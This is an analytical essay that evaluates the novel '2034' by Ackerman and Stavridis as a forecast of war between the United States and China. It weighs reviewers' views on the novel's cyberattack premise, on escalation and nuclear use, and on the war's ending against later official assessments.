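# How "2034" by Elliot Ackerman and James Stavridis was judged as a forecast of war between the United States and China

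## The novel, the war it describes and what its authors claimed for it

*2034: A Novel of the Next World War* is a thriller about a war between the United States and China that begins with a clash in the South China Sea and ends in nuclear strikes on four cities. Penguin Press published it on March 9, 2021. The idea came from James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had been NATO's Supreme Allied Commander and then dean of the Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy at Tufts University. His co-author, Elliot Ackerman, is a former Marine officer who served five tours in Iraq and Afghanistan and whose novel *Dark at the Crossing* was a finalist for the National Book Award. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How an admiral and a war vet-turned-novelist teamed up* (2021), Stavridis pitched the book in the fall of 2018 to his editor, who replied that Stavridis was not a novelist but that he knew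 someone who was. They divided the work roughly by profession, with Stavridis supplying the strategic moves and Ackerman the characters.

### The war in the novel

The story opens on March 12, 2034, with Captain Sarah Hunt leading three destroyers past Mischief Reef in the Spratly Islands. They are on a freedom of navigation patrol, in which US warships sail through waters claimed by another state to show that the United States rejects the claim. They come upon a smoking trawler, the *Wén Rui*. Hunt's sailors board it, find advanced electronics and refuse to give it back. The trawler is bait, and Chinese warships led by the carrier *Zheng He* close in. A cyberattack then cuts the Americans off from their communications, sensors and computer-controlled weapons, leaving the patrol unable to defend itself.

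Three American destroyers go on patrol in the novel and two sink, although accounts differ on the number lost. At a Carnegie Council book talk in March 2021, Stavridis included "sinking three American destroyers" in a list of acts that could wreck trade between the United States and China. The opening chapter of *2034* names the three ships on patrol: the *John Paul Jones*, the *Carl Levin* and the *Chung-Hoon*. Roopinder Singh, in his newspaper review *2034 is all three*, identifies the last two as the ships lost. Caleb Nelson, in *Book Review*, written for an Air University journal, says the third limps back to Japan with the news.

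On the same day, Major Chris "Wedge" Mitchell, a Marine pilot, is testing a stealth device in an F-35 near the Strait of Hormuz. In the opening chapter, he switches off the autopilot for the pleasure of flying by hand and follows his flight plan into Iranian airspace. Someone then takes over his controls remotely, and he ends the day as a prisoner of Iran. In summaries of the book, including Ackerman's own, hijackers steer the plane into Iranian airspace instead. China's defense attaché in Washington, Admiral Lin Bao, tells the White House that the two incidents are connected and offers to trade the pilot and his plane for the trawler.

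The talks fail and the power goes out. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council audience that the Chinese "blink the entire East Coast". Kathryn Urban, a graduate student writing in American University's *Book Review of 2034*, describes a shutdown of all White House systems, while Kirkus Reviews' *2034* describes a nationwide blackout, perhaps combining this outage with a later one. Washington sends the Seventh Fleet to the South China Sea, including two carrier strike groups, each made up of an aircraft carrier and the warships and aircraft that sail with it. The same Chinese technology cripples the fleet, and by Nelson's count the Chinese sink 37 of 40 ships, including the carriers *Gerald R. Ford* and *Doris Miller*.

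China now invades Taiwan. Kenddrick Chan (2021), in *2034*, a review for the London School of Economics' foreign policy think tank, explains that cyber cloaking and faked satellite signals deny US forces the coordinates they need to hit the invasion fleet, and the island falls. Russia cuts the undersea cables that carry America's internet traffic. The East Coast goes offline, the Midwest loses 80 percent of its connectivity, the West Coast loses half, and power fails across the country. In Chan's reading, the Americans blame China for the sabotage.

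By this point the US president has authorized tactical nuclear weapons. These are meant for limited military use, unlike strategic weapons, which target an enemy's homeland and main forces, but in the novel they fall on cities. According to the review of *2034* in Asian Review of Books, forces from the carrier *Enterprise*, with Hunt in command, hit the port of Zhanjiang with a 150-kiloton weapon. Nelson apparently puts the dead at 10 million. China destroys San Diego and Galveston in return, and Russia takes the opportunity to seize a strip of Poland leading to its Baltic territory of Kaliningrad. The president then orders strikes on three more Chinese cities, including Shanghai, with aircraft led by Mitchell, whom Iran has released.

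India intervenes by force, sinking the *Zheng He* and shooting down most of the American planes, but Mitchell gets through and dies dropping his bomb on Shanghai. The bomb kills more than 30 million people. China does not retaliate. The New Delhi Peace Accords end the war, the United Nations moves to Mumbai, and Beijing executes Lin Bao for the loss of the carrier.

### A warning or a prediction

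Nikolas Gvosdev, who works at the US Naval War College and co-hosted the Carnegie Council talk, said his students tend to describe either a future that is coming and needs preparing for, or one that could come unless somebody acts. He asked the authors which kind they had written. Stavridis chose the second. He said the book was "not predictive—at least, I hope it's not predictive", and called it cautionary fiction, meaning a story that shows a possible disaster so that readers will act to prevent it.

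The two kinds of claim need different tests. A prediction that something will happen can be tested by waiting for the date, but a warning describes what could happen, through particular steps, if nobody changes course. If the warning works, the event never happens, so a peaceful 2034 would neither refute nor vindicate the novel. Critics can still judge before then whether each step is possible and whether it leads to the next. Most of the expert reviewers did this, and their main doubts concern the cyberattack and the way the nuclear exchange stops.

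A warning does contain a modest prediction, that the present course leads toward the danger. In the same conversation, Stavridis asked listeners to suppose that "the trend lines are driving us toward a war with China" within 10 to 15 years, and added that he thought this "inarguable". This is compatible with a warning, because a trend can push toward war without making it certain. But "inarguable" is too strong. His main support was recent testimony by two admirals about a possible Chinese move on Taiwan, which is expert opinion about a different starting point from the novel's. He also gave a reason for doubt, saying that the United States and China trade more in a day than the United States and the Soviet Union did in a year. He hoped this would help keep the peace, though he recalled that Europe's economies had also been intertwined in 1914.

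The comparison with 1914 fits only part of the plot. Stavridis spoke repeatedly of nations "sleepwalking" into war, yet in the novel China plans the first clash, lures the Americans into it and sends the fleet that attacks them. The sleepwalking comes later, when a war that Beijing expected to keep small grows beyond its control. The planned attack suggests a need for deterrence, which means convincing an attacker that it would fail or lose more than it gained, while the later drift suggests a need for diplomacy and crisis talks. Stavridis recommended both. He wanted the United States, China and Russia to negotiate over cyberweapons, and he listed five things for Americans to work on: understanding China, keeping allies, improving technology (including artificial intelligence), repairing divisions at home, and imagining bad outcomes in advance.

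Ackerman and Stavridis wrote a novel because they hoped that imagining a war would help prevent it. Ackerman argued in several interviews that Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the pandemic were failures of imagination. He told the columnist Trudy Rubin, in *An admiral and a novelist want you to imagine a nuclear war*, that imagining such a war is "a good inoculation". Stavridis believed that during the Cold War, books and films such as *Fail-Safe*, *On the Beach* and *Dr. Strangelove* motivated people to avoid a nuclear war by showing them what it would be like. He offered little evidence for this beyond the fact that the war never came, though he may be right.

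Pearl Harbor is an awkward counterexample, because people had imagined something very like it. In *Reviewing 2034*, Martin Petersen, a former head of East Asian analysis at the CIA, recalls that Hector Bywater published a novel in 1925 about a surprise Japanese attack on the United States, and that the Japanese high command reputedly read it. He also recalls that Admiral Harry Yarnell showed in a 1932 war game how such an attack on Pearl Harbor could work, but Yarnell's superiors dismissed the result. Even a vivid book may not convince leaders who doubt such warnings.

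### How the story got its date

Ackerman and Stavridis settled on the year 2034 late, and largely for artistic reasons. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council audience that the early drafts carried a date "in pencil", possibly as late as the 2050s, and that it gradually moved closer. They realized only late in the process that the year would be the title. They wanted readers to know from the first page when the story takes place, and Ackerman liked the echo of Orwell's *1984*. He did not mention any calculation about Chinese shipbuilding or American budgets. The date is best treated as a sign of how near the danger felt to two well-informed people in 2019 and 2020.

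While drafting the novel, Ackerman and Stavridis had to rework the history of their main Iranian character after the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani was killed in January 2020. They also had to add the pandemic.

Other features of this future also owe something to the needs of a story. Ackerman told the Los Angeles Times that he and Stavridis began with the idea that the United States had finished two world wars in the twentieth century that it had not started. They wanted a war that America and China start and somebody else finishes. India's part follows from that design, although Stavridis also believes that India will shape the century, mainly because of its population and its democracy. Ackerman explained the near absence of allies by saying that a short book with five main characters had little room for Europe. Stavridis said that America's isolation in 2034 was no coincidence, and perhaps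 the darkest thing in the scenario. It is hard to say how much of that isolation is a forecast and how much of it just keeps the plot simple.

### Reviews, endorsements and sales

The general press liked the book, mostly as storytelling. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, called it a compelling thriller and recommended it to national leaders, in Mandarin as well as English. In *The New York Times*, Claire Jarvis praised the characters and their inner conflicts about the war. *The Washington Post* found the novel crisp and well paced and took it as a warning about dependence on networked devices. This praise does not show that the war could happen as described, since a reviewer can admire a warning, and even want presidents to read it, without having checked whether events could unfold that way.

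Publishers Weekly's *2034* came closer to such a finding, promising a reward to readers who want "a realistic look at how a future world war might play out", but the one-paragraph review gave no reasons for the word "realistic". *The Wall Street Journal*'s reviewer was more careful. In passages reprinted on the publisher's page, Penguin Random House's *2034*, the reviewer credits Stavridis with understanding how fleets work and thinking hard about strategic risk, and calls the novel's picture of the world "well supported by facts". That phrase covers only the world "before the central conflict", and a longer quotation in Janklow & Nesbit's *2034 by Elliot Ackerman and Admiral James Stavridis USN* (2021), a notice from Ackerman's literary agency, goes straight on to the wealth and power of the United States. From the war itself, the reviewer drew the lesson that wars are unpredictable.

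Specialist reviewers sometimes preferred the scenario to the storytelling. Petersen thought the characters "a bit wooden" but recommended the book for its scenario. Specialists also disagreed with the trade press about whether it works as a warning. Publishers Weekly said the book depicted the human toll of the conflict well. Nelson found that toll "academic, remote", noting that almost the only personal loss among the main characters is one man's unpleasant ex-wife, who was in Galveston. Joshua Conaway, in *Book Review*, wished the book had included the voice of even one resident of San Diego or Shanghai. These complaints are serious by the authors' own standard, because Ackerman and Stavridis chose fiction over another policy book in the belief that it would make people feel what such a war would be like.

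The endorsements are weaker evidence than any of the reviews, since publishers collect them to sell books. Jim Mattis, the former defense secretary and Marine general, wrote that the novel "presents a realistic series of miscalculations". Robert Gates, another former defense secretary, called it a reminder of how quickly events can spin out of control. Their experience gives their opinions some weight, but a blurb of two or three sentences contains no argument to examine. Neither man addressed the cyberattack or the ending.

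Stavridis told the Carnegie Council audience that the book was number six on *The New York Times* bestseller list and that he hoped it would stay on the fiction list. According to Penguin Random House's publisher's notice, *“2034” Novel by Ackerman and Stavridis Launched with WIRED Magazine Takeover*, *WIRED* devoted its whole February 2021 issue to the novel and ran the first part online in six installments.

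### The political assumptions, seen from 2026

The novel guesses at the domestic politics behind the war. John Nagl (2021), a retired Army officer who reviewed *2034* for *Joint Force Quarterly*, sets out the main points. The president is a woman with no party, who won in 2032 because neither major party could unite enough of the country. She followed Mike Pence, who served a single term. Vladimir Putin, well into his eighties, still rules Russia. Nagl found none of this entirely implausible in 2021.

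As of 2026, events have refuted none of the three guesses, though a Pence presidency looks unlikely. Under Nagl's chronology, Pence would have to win the 2028 election, and he abandoned his last campaign in October 2023, before the first primary. An independent president looks no more likely, since the two major parties still dominate national politics. Stavridis gave no firm date for that change, saying it might take 10 to 15 years or 50 to 75. Putin still being in office is the most likely of the three. He won another six-year term in March 2024, and constitutional amendments adopted in 2020 let him run again in 2030, which could keep him in power until 2036.

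In the novel, India is strong partly because it came through the pandemic with little harm. Nelson remarked that this assumption had seemed much more plausible when he read the book in March 2021 than when he reviewed it in May.

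## Whether China could disable the US fleet by cyberattack

The war in *2034* depends on a cyberattack that leaves the American patrol defenseless. For the attack to work as written, four things have to be true. China must be able to enter US military networks. One attack must silence ships, aircraft and the White House at once. The United States must be unable to defend itself or respond with a cyberattack of its own. And China's advantage must last into a second battle, even though the Americans already know about it by then.

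Reviewers disagreed less about the cyberattack than their verdicts suggest. Those who found it plausible mostly meant that China might break into US military computers and that US forces depend heavily on them, while those who found it absurd mostly objected to how much the attack achieves in the novel.

### Getting into the networks

Nagl called the book "sadly plausible". To him, a US military open to cyberattack did not seem implausible after the Colonial Pipeline hack of May 2021, when criminals attacked a company that supplies much of the East Coast's fuel and the company shut its pipeline for several days. But he wrote that American defenses were unlikely to be as vulnerable to surprise as the novel suggests.

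His two views are consistent. He finds it plausible that an enemy could exploit America's overreliance on technology, but doubts that the danger is as large as the novel depicts. The lessons he draws, about hubris and failing to understand an adversary, do not depend on a cyberattack disabling the fleet completely. His example is still weak support for the novel. The hackers struck a private company, which chose to shut down the pipeline as a precaution, so the attack is little evidence that hackers could disable the weapons on a destroyer.

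Petersen and Chan also accept that the US military is vulnerable to cyberattack, though neither explains how China would get into its systems. Petersen describes the military's dependence on technology in the novel as "a huge vulnerability" and doesn't dispute the portrayal. He adds that experts in cyber defense already wonder whether the country has had its "Cyber Pearl Harbor". Chan argues that the digital components that make modern weapons efficient become a "lethal vulnerability" once an enemy can interfere with them. But he values the book for making readers rethink their reliance on digital technology, not for its account of how a war might happen.

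Urban finds it "far-fetched" that Chinese hackers could seamlessly penetrate US military networks. She thinks China's real strengths are in influence operations, which manipulate public opinion, and in stealing intellectual property. This is a fair summary of what China was best known for in 2021, but it is weaker evidence of what China could do in a war, since a government has good reason to hide its most damaging capabilities until it needs them. Stealing intellectual property by hacking also requires penetrating networks, though not necessarily military ones.

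### Silencing everything at once

The novel never explains the technology. Conaway calls it "just a plot device" for starting the escalation. Benjamin Woodson, in *Book Review* in the same Air University journal, calls it "cyber magic" and says the plot cannot move without it. Mark Bernstein (2021), in *2034*, a review on a personal website, finds the result "often ridiculous". In his summary, somebody in China apparently presses a button, every US satellite stops working, and three destroyers never fire a shot.

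Reviewers disagreed about what the weapon is. Nelson describes a jamming system that takes control of every computer within a certain radius. Urban describes hackers entering the fleet's networks, and Chan adds cloaking and false satellite signals. A jammer with a limited range might explain the defeat at Mischief Reef without anyone having entered a network beforehand, but it could not also reach the White House and a fighter near Iran. Hackers could in principle reach all three, but they would presumably have to break into several very different systems and keep every break-in secret until the same day.

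Ackerman and Stavridis had reasons to be vague about how the cyberattack works. Stavridis, a retired admiral, could hardly publish real weaknesses in Navy ships, and Chan praises the novel for showing the attack through its effect on the characters instead of its technical details. But without those details, readers cannot check whether the attack, on which the novel's war depends, could work.

Woodson also notices a hole in the plot. China treats the Americans' refusal to return the trawler as grounds for sinking their ships, but its cyberattack has left the Americans unable to return it.

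### No defense and no reply

Urban quotes a passage in which the narrator explains that the Americans would have threatened China with a massive cyberattack but could not launch one. She finds this helplessness as far-fetched as the break-in, although she grants that the book makes the risk of complacency clear.

Matt Brazil (2021), who served at the US embassy in Beijing and co-wrote a book on Chinese espionage, points out in *A Wild Ride into a Future War with China* that the National Security Agency "goes almost unmentioned" in the novel. The NSA spies on foreign communications and helps protect US military networks, so it would be central to any cyber conflict with China. Brazil adds that the Americans of 2034 seem not to have made "a single solid technological and military advance since 2021". He also objects that Ackerman and Stavridis don't explain how China overcame its own problems,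 including its mediocre record at getting different branches of its military to fight together.

Probably the strongest objection to the premise is that China's hackers could become very good by 2034, but could achieve total dominance only if their opponents made no progress for 13 years. Brazil still called the scenario "all too believable", mainly because he found the way both sides slide toward destruction convincing.

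In *War With China Over Taiwan Is Not A Fictional Worry*, an interview for the magazine *Noema*, Nathan Gardels (2021) asked Stavridis how far away the technological imbalance in the novel was. Stavridis replied that the United States had "a slight edge" in offensive cyber technology, artificial intelligence, machine learning and quantum computing, but that the edge was shrinking fast. He cited the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government panel led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work. He thought there was "a strong possibility" that China would be ahead in all these fields in 10 to 15 years, but said that America still had time to change course.

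This answers the complaint that China was not dominant in 2021, which Ackerman and Stavridis never claimed, but it does not show that a leader in cyber technology can disable a rival's navy. By Stavridis's own account the United States was the leader in 2021, and nothing public suggests that it could have disabled the Chinese fleet. His estimate of the lead is also hard to check because, as Chan observes, nobody has a reasonable way to measure cyber capabilities. Chan was explaining why arms control would be difficult, but the problem is just as serious for forecasting who will be ahead.

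### The second battle

The second surprise attack in *2034* is harder to believe than the first, because one destroyer gets home from the first clash and the Navy therefore has witnesses before the Seventh Fleet sails into the same trap. In *The War We Dread*, a 2022 review for the defense website War on the Rocks, Justin Lynch and Emma Morrison complain that US commanders "blithely ignore" the new Chinese capabilities and send in carriers without fixing the vulnerabilities they have just discovered.

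This objection is more to how people behave in the novel than to the technology, and it can be partly answered. *Book Review* (2021), from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes an American public in the novel that clamors for revenge and a national security adviser looking for a chance to project power. Under that pressure, a president might send the fleet too soon. James Farwell admired the book for this kind of lesson in *2034* (2022), a review for the National Defense University's journal *PRISM*. He found its scenario more plausible than that of *Ghost Fleet*, an earlier novel about a high-tech war in the Pacific, and argued that leaders' judgment matters more than their machines. This makes a reckless order believable, but it doesn't explain why American engineers make no progress at all when the fleet's survival is at stake.

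The Americans later recover. Woodson compares this to the film *Independence Day*, in which pluck defeats a superior enemy. The Americans work around the Chinese technology without learning to defeat it. According to Bernstein, they tear the electronics out of fighter planes and fly them as pilots did in the Second World War.

India's role in the novel makes the premise even less plausible. Chan points out that India has secretly acquired the same cyber and stealth capabilities as China and uses them to sink the *Zheng He*. Chan concludes that such weapons are a "two-edged sword" that could win a country one battle and lose it the next. But if India could match China without anyone noticing, it is harder to see why the United States, starting from the lead that Stavridis described, could not do the same.

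### Carriers without the cyberattack

An essay in Persuasion, an online magazine, calls the idea that China will dominate cyberspace "a useful admonition", though its author doubts that the dominance will be so complete. The essay's more original argument is that carriers can operate near enemy shores and still matter in the novel only because the cyberattack causes total blindness. If the attack were less effective, long-range cruise and ballistic missiles would threaten the carriers so badly that the Navy would probably withdraw them early in the war, leaving the heroic pilots with little to do. The author suspects that the story would have gone very differently if Stavridis had commanded submarines instead of a carrier strike group.

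This argument is missing a step, because blinding the Americans should make their carriers easier to sink. To hit a moving ship from more than a thousand miles away, China has to find it, track it and pass its position to the missile crews, so blinding protects a carrier only if China is blinded too. The essay's phrase about blinding "command authorities" could cover both sides, and something similar happens to China when India attacks the *Zheng He*. But the main cyberattack in the novel blinds only the Americans, and it does not save the *Gerald R. Ford* or the *Doris Miller*. The argument applies best to the *Enterprise*, which gets close enough to strike Zhanjiang after most of the Seventh Fleet has been sunk.

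Even with this correction, blinding the US fleet by cyberattack gives Ackerman and Stavridis a reason to have the fleets meet at sea, when missiles launched from the Chinese mainland might have decided the outcome first. Brazil mentions war games sponsored by the research organization RAND in which the US side lost many warships, as well as bases on Guam and Okinawa, and failed to stop an invasion of Taiwan.

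Later official evidence supports this. In its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*, the Department of War judged that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from the mainland and, in sufficient volume, could seriously challenge US forces. By the end of 2024, China had more than 500 satellites able to gather intelligence, which improved its ability to detect American carriers.

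China's missiles could inflict a disaster on the US fleet near China even if the fleet's computers worked perfectly. That makes the novel's plot less likely but supports its warning about American confidence at sea. The missiles are vulnerable too, because, according to the Department of War, the reach of China's forces depends largely on the networks that link their sensors, commanders and weapons. In a real war each side would probably try to blind the other, whereas for most of the novel only China succeeds.

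### A world war fought by one navy

Nagl, an Army man, could not remember a single mention of the Army or the Air Force in the book, and noted that its chief villain is a former West Point football player. Conaway thought the main character "seems to be the US Navy" and attributed this to Stavridis's career. Lynch and Morrison wrote that a newcomer might conclude that wars consist of carrier battles and occasional cyberattacks, in which armies and air forces play no part and allies play a very small one.

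These omissions make blinding the fleet by cyberattack look more decisive than it would be. A country that has lost a fleet may still have submarines, long-range bombers, aircraft on allied bases and troops armed with missiles. China would have to blind or destroy these as well. "2034" leaves most of them out, so a naval defeat becomes close to a national one, which helps to explain why the novel's US president resorts to nuclear weapons so soon.

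Lynch and Morrison also say that the novel ignores space warfare, which is odd in a story where so much depends on satellites. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) has since reported that adversaries are using jammers against American satellites and that disruptive attacks on space services have become more common. It also reported that Ukraine, which had no space infrastructure of its own, kept its forces connected through commercial networks such as Starlink. This is a reason to doubt a total blackout, because an attacker would have trouble silencing thousands of small satellites at once.

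Lynch and Morrison also complain that the novel describes the effects of cyberattacks but never how they work. Readers might decide that the answer is to rely less on technology, when the answer could be to secure it better. Oddly, only the Americans in the novel have to learn this lesson, even though China depends on computers too.

Lynch and Morrison think the book, despite its gadgets, understates how much war is changing. The attacks in *2034* mostly interrupt communications and decisions. Lynch and Morrison expect artificial intelligence to change how commanders decide, by finding patterns in huge amounts of data that no human could find, and to make the speed of decisions more important. Lynch had worked for the same commission on artificial intelligence that Stavridis cited. The two also note that Chinese planners are shifting their focus from ships and aircraft to contests between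 whole networks. If Lynch and Morrison are right, a fleet in 2034 would depend on its data links even more than the one in the novel, and losing those links would do it more harm.

### Stavridis's forecast in 2026

The reviewers wrote in 2021 and 2022, before the United States had published much of its current account of Chinese hacking. The main public evidence since then is the Volt Typhoon campaign. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment described it as an effort to gain access to critical infrastructure in advance for attacks "during crisis or conflict", MeriTalk reported. The Department of War found that the campaign could disrupt the military's ability to mobilize.

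These findings weaken Urban's account of China's strengths. China still steals information on a large scale, but it also prepares for sabotage, and the Department of War notes that access gained for spying could also be used for an attack. According to the department, texts affiliated with the People's Liberation Army stress using cyber operations early in a war against an enemy's weapons and its command and control, meaning the people, networks and procedures through which leaders direct their forces. This is close to how the novel opens.

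The Pentagon describes much smaller effects than the novel does. It says that China could "at a minimum" cause localized, temporary disruption to critical infrastructure, such as a natural gas pipeline, for days to weeks. This minimum does not rule out worse disruption, and the likely first targets include military command and logistics networks. Even so, the Pentagon's account suggests a force that would struggle to organize and supply itself, which is less severe than the novel's fleet being unable to fire.

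More intrusions came to light in 2026. In August the NSA (2026) and the FBI warned that a China-linked group called QTFY had targeted the military, critical infrastructure and defense contractors. According to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026), the US Justice Department said that the firm behind the hacks had China's military and its civilian intelligence agency as clients. In October, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (David DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on research into a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks.

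China can get into important American networks, and Volt Typhoon's return shows how hard the group is to keep out. But none of these accounts describes hackers taking over a warship's weapons, or cutting off communications for ships, aircraft and the White House at once. Such a weakness could still exist, since governments would keep it secret if they knew of it. The discovery of these intrusions does show that American defenders are active and sometimes successful, unlike the nearly absent ones in the novel.

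Stavridis's 10 to 15 years end between 2031 and 2036, so his forecast cannot be judged yet. In its March 2026 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community called China the "most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) faults the assessment for understating cyber risks. The assessment ranks threats to the United States but does not compare Chinese and American capabilities, so it does not show which country leads in offensive cyber technology. According to the assessment, no country has yet built a quantum computer that can break commonly used encryption.

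In artificial intelligence, the same agencies judged that the United States was still ahead and that China, its most capable competitor, aimed to take the lead by 2030. Farwell recalls that Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in 2021 saying that China's lead in the field was already insurmountable. Others disputed this, and the agencies' judgment counts against it. Stavridis's more cautious forecast could still come true. Even then, a Chinese lead might not make cyber-blinding possible, because defenders use the technology too. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Tulsi Gabbard (2026) told senators as director of national intelligence that artificial intelligence would probably accelerate cyber threats but was making both attackers and defenders faster and more effective.

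## Whether the war would escalate and stop as the novel says

Even if China could blind an American fleet, its leaders would need a reason to do it. The war would then have to grow into a nuclear exchange and end after four cities were destroyed. Strategists call such a series of increasingly violent steps an escalation ladder, and Stavridis told Gardels that the novel was meant to show how misunderstanding it could lead to a war that neither side wanted. Most reviewers found the escalation easier to believe than the way it ended, but Woodson found neither believable.

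### Why China would start it

Urban thinks it "far-fetched" that Beijing would deliberately provoke a war to settle its claim to the South China Sea, as it does in the novel. Woodson adds that sinking warships is a wildly disproportionate response to a refusal to hand back a trawler. He points out that when Soviet pilots defected in advanced aircraft, governments settled the matter without shooting. This comparison is weakened by Woodson's own inference that China staged the incident to start a war it thought it could win, which makes the refusal a pretext rather than the cause.

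In the novel, according to The Strategist's *From the bookshelf* (2021), a review from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, China has brought its military up to world-class standards, a goal it has set for 2035, and moves quickly to push foreign navies out of the South China Sea and take Taiwan. Urban notes that China's leaders do not expect nuclear escalation, and the Lowy Institute's reviewer observes that both governments think they can use force without setting off an all-out war. Urban is probably right that Beijing would not choose the war it gets in the novel, but in the novel Beijing expects a much smaller one.

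In his 2021 Persuasion essay, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama defends that gamble as fiction. He expects "armchair strategists" to object that no Chinese leader would risk sinking three American warships because it would trigger a general war. He finds the gamble the "frighteningly plausible" part of the book because fear of such a war restrains both sides. The United States would have as much to lose as China, and Chinese leaders might count on that to hold Washington back.

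Japan reasoned this way in 1941. According to Fukuyama, the planners of Pearl Harbor did not think they could win a general war against the United States, but they expected the Americans to back down rather than bear the losses of one, leaving Japan free to act in Manchuria, Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. They were wrong, as the Chinese are in the novel. Fukuyama wonders whether Americans would accept such losses again, now that a war could bring mass casualties at home.

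The comparison with Japan shows that a government can convince itself to take such a gamble, but not that China is likely to. Japan was under an American oil embargo and expected to grow weaker if it waited, whereas the novel's China is rich, rising and able to wait.

In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), Air Force colonel Mark Jacobsen compares *2034* with two other novels about a war between the United States and China and concludes that none of them gives the war a "sensible strategic logic". He attributes this to the subject, since such a war would be a catastrophe with no clear end. Governments do start wars without a sensible strategy, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor, which partly answers his criticism. Jacobsen also finds China's worldwide plan "curiously free of friction", which is odd in a story about miscalculation.

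### Whether the United States would wait

Woodson thinks the war should have turned nuclear almost at once. He says the cyberattack cuts American leaders off from their nuclear forces. He argues that any administration since the 1960s would have seen that as a first strike or an attempt to disable the American response, and would have answered with massive retaliation. In his view, Ackerman and Stavridis leave this out and rely on "cyber magic" to prevent the retaliation.

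It is unclear whether the attack reaches the nuclear forces. Reviewers describe a blackout of the fleet, the White House and the East Coast, but the Pentagon designed its nuclear command and control to survive the loss of Washington. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the network has an estimated 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They include the E-4B, a flying command center for use if an enemy destroys the command centers on the ground, and the E-6B, an aircraft that relays orders to missile submarines.

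Some members of Congress doubt that the network could keep working under cyberattack, so perhaps China could disable all of it in 2034. But a president who had lost all contact with the nuclear forces could not order them to retaliate. Woodson's argument therefore depends on a partial blackout, severe enough to look like a first strike but not to block the order.

Woodson's view of how seriously Washington would take such an attack is better supported. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the nuclear policy in force when the novel appeared, reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which "could include" non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. But Woodson is much more certain than that wording justifies. The Pentagon deliberately kept some ambiguity about what would bring a nuclear response, and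 it wrote that any decision to use nuclear weapons would follow a deliberative process.

American policy does not require the retaliation to be immediate or massive either. The Pentagon's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* states that the United States does not rely on launching its weapons while under attack, because its forces can absorb a first strike and still respond. Both reviews also state the goal of ending any conflict at the lowest possible level of damage.

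A president would also have a practical reason to wait. The American warning system compares two independent kinds of evidence, such as radar and infrared satellite data, and a cyberattack with no missiles behind it would produce neither. Woodson's fear is most realistic if the warning systems fail too, because the president would then have to guess whether missiles were coming. Woodson is right to expect nuclear alarm in the first hours of this war, but he only assumes that the United States would retaliate massively at once.

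### How the war turns nuclear

Fukuyama points out that the novel's president has few conventional options left by the time she turns to tactical nuclear weapons. The Strategist's reviewer writes that the Chinese do not know where Washington's red lines are and provoke the first nuclear strike unintentionally.

The president also faces public pressure. Ackerman told the Carnegie Council audience that the public rallies around the captured pilot under the slogan "Free Wedge", which forces her into a more hawkish position than she might have chosen. He compared her fear of looking weak to John F. Kennedy's, which he blamed for miscalculations in places like Vietnam.

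These pressures make her decision understandable, but the plot also depends on a reckless national security adviser. Nagl thinks his part is larger than is strictly plausible, and Jacobsen calls him the book's only real villain. Relying on one bad adviser is convenient, but the story is supposed to be about mistakes on all sides.

Woodson objects that the strike on Zhanjiang kills 10 million people "despite US policy of not striking populated cities". The policy is narrower. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that the United States would not intentionally target civilians in violation of the law of armed conflict, and that it had a long-standing policy of not purposely threatening them. Zhanjiang is the headquarters of China's navy in the South China Sea, so American planners could call it a military target. They would still have to argue that the military gain justified killing civilians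 on that scale, which is hard to imagine. The later order to bomb Shanghai and two other cities is even harder to reconcile with the policy.

### Whether a nuclear war could stop

Lynch and Morrison draw from the novel the lesson that "a limited nuclear war might be possible". They find this a relief, because the war stops short of apocalypse, but also terrifying, because leaders who believe nuclear war can be limited may be more willing to start one. The novel cannot show that the lesson is true, because Ackerman and Stavridis chose where the nuclear exchange stops. Lynch and Morrison also note that the study of nuclear war rests almost entirely on theory and speculation. Their warning holds even if the lesson is false, because leaders who wrongly believe nuclear war can be limited could be just as willing to use the weapons.

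Stavridis does not seem to share the belief. In June 2021 he spoke at a seminar held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers. Its co-chair, the former energy secretary Ernest Moniz, asked him whether using tactical nuclear weapons would ever be sensible. Stavridis replied that he found it "very difficult to see" how the United States could use one and "avoid the use of a strategic level one".

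Stavridis told Moniz that a small nuclear war would become a large one. The novel follows that course up to the strike on Shanghai, by which point the war is strategic, whatever the bombs are called. China then does not strike back. Conaway calls this halt the least realistic part of the book and finds it almost impossible to believe that Beijing would spare Los Angeles and New York. The ending does not strictly contradict Stavridis's warning, since he did not say that a large nuclear war could never end, but nothing in the warning suggests that it would end after four cities.

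The best defense of the ending is a detail in Nelson's summary. The Americans try to call off the raid before the bomb falls, so the destruction of Shanghai is partly an accident, and China might hold back if it knew this and believed it. In *Fail-Safe*, one of the Cold War stories that Stavridis admires, American bombers destroy Moscow by mistake, and the president has New York bombed to keep the Soviet Union from retaliating. Beijing might similarly see the earlier loss of San Diego and Galveston in *2034* as partly offsetting the loss of Shanghai. But China has lost far more people, and its leaders would have to trust an enemy's explanation within hours of losing the city.

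The Pentagon has since moved toward the idea that worries Lynch and Morrison. In August 2026 officials said a forthcoming review would recommend more options for limited nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, said he wanted options that might manage escalation without "an inexorable spiral". He reasons that a threat of all-out nuclear war over a regional dispute is not credible, because a president would probably refuse to carry it out.

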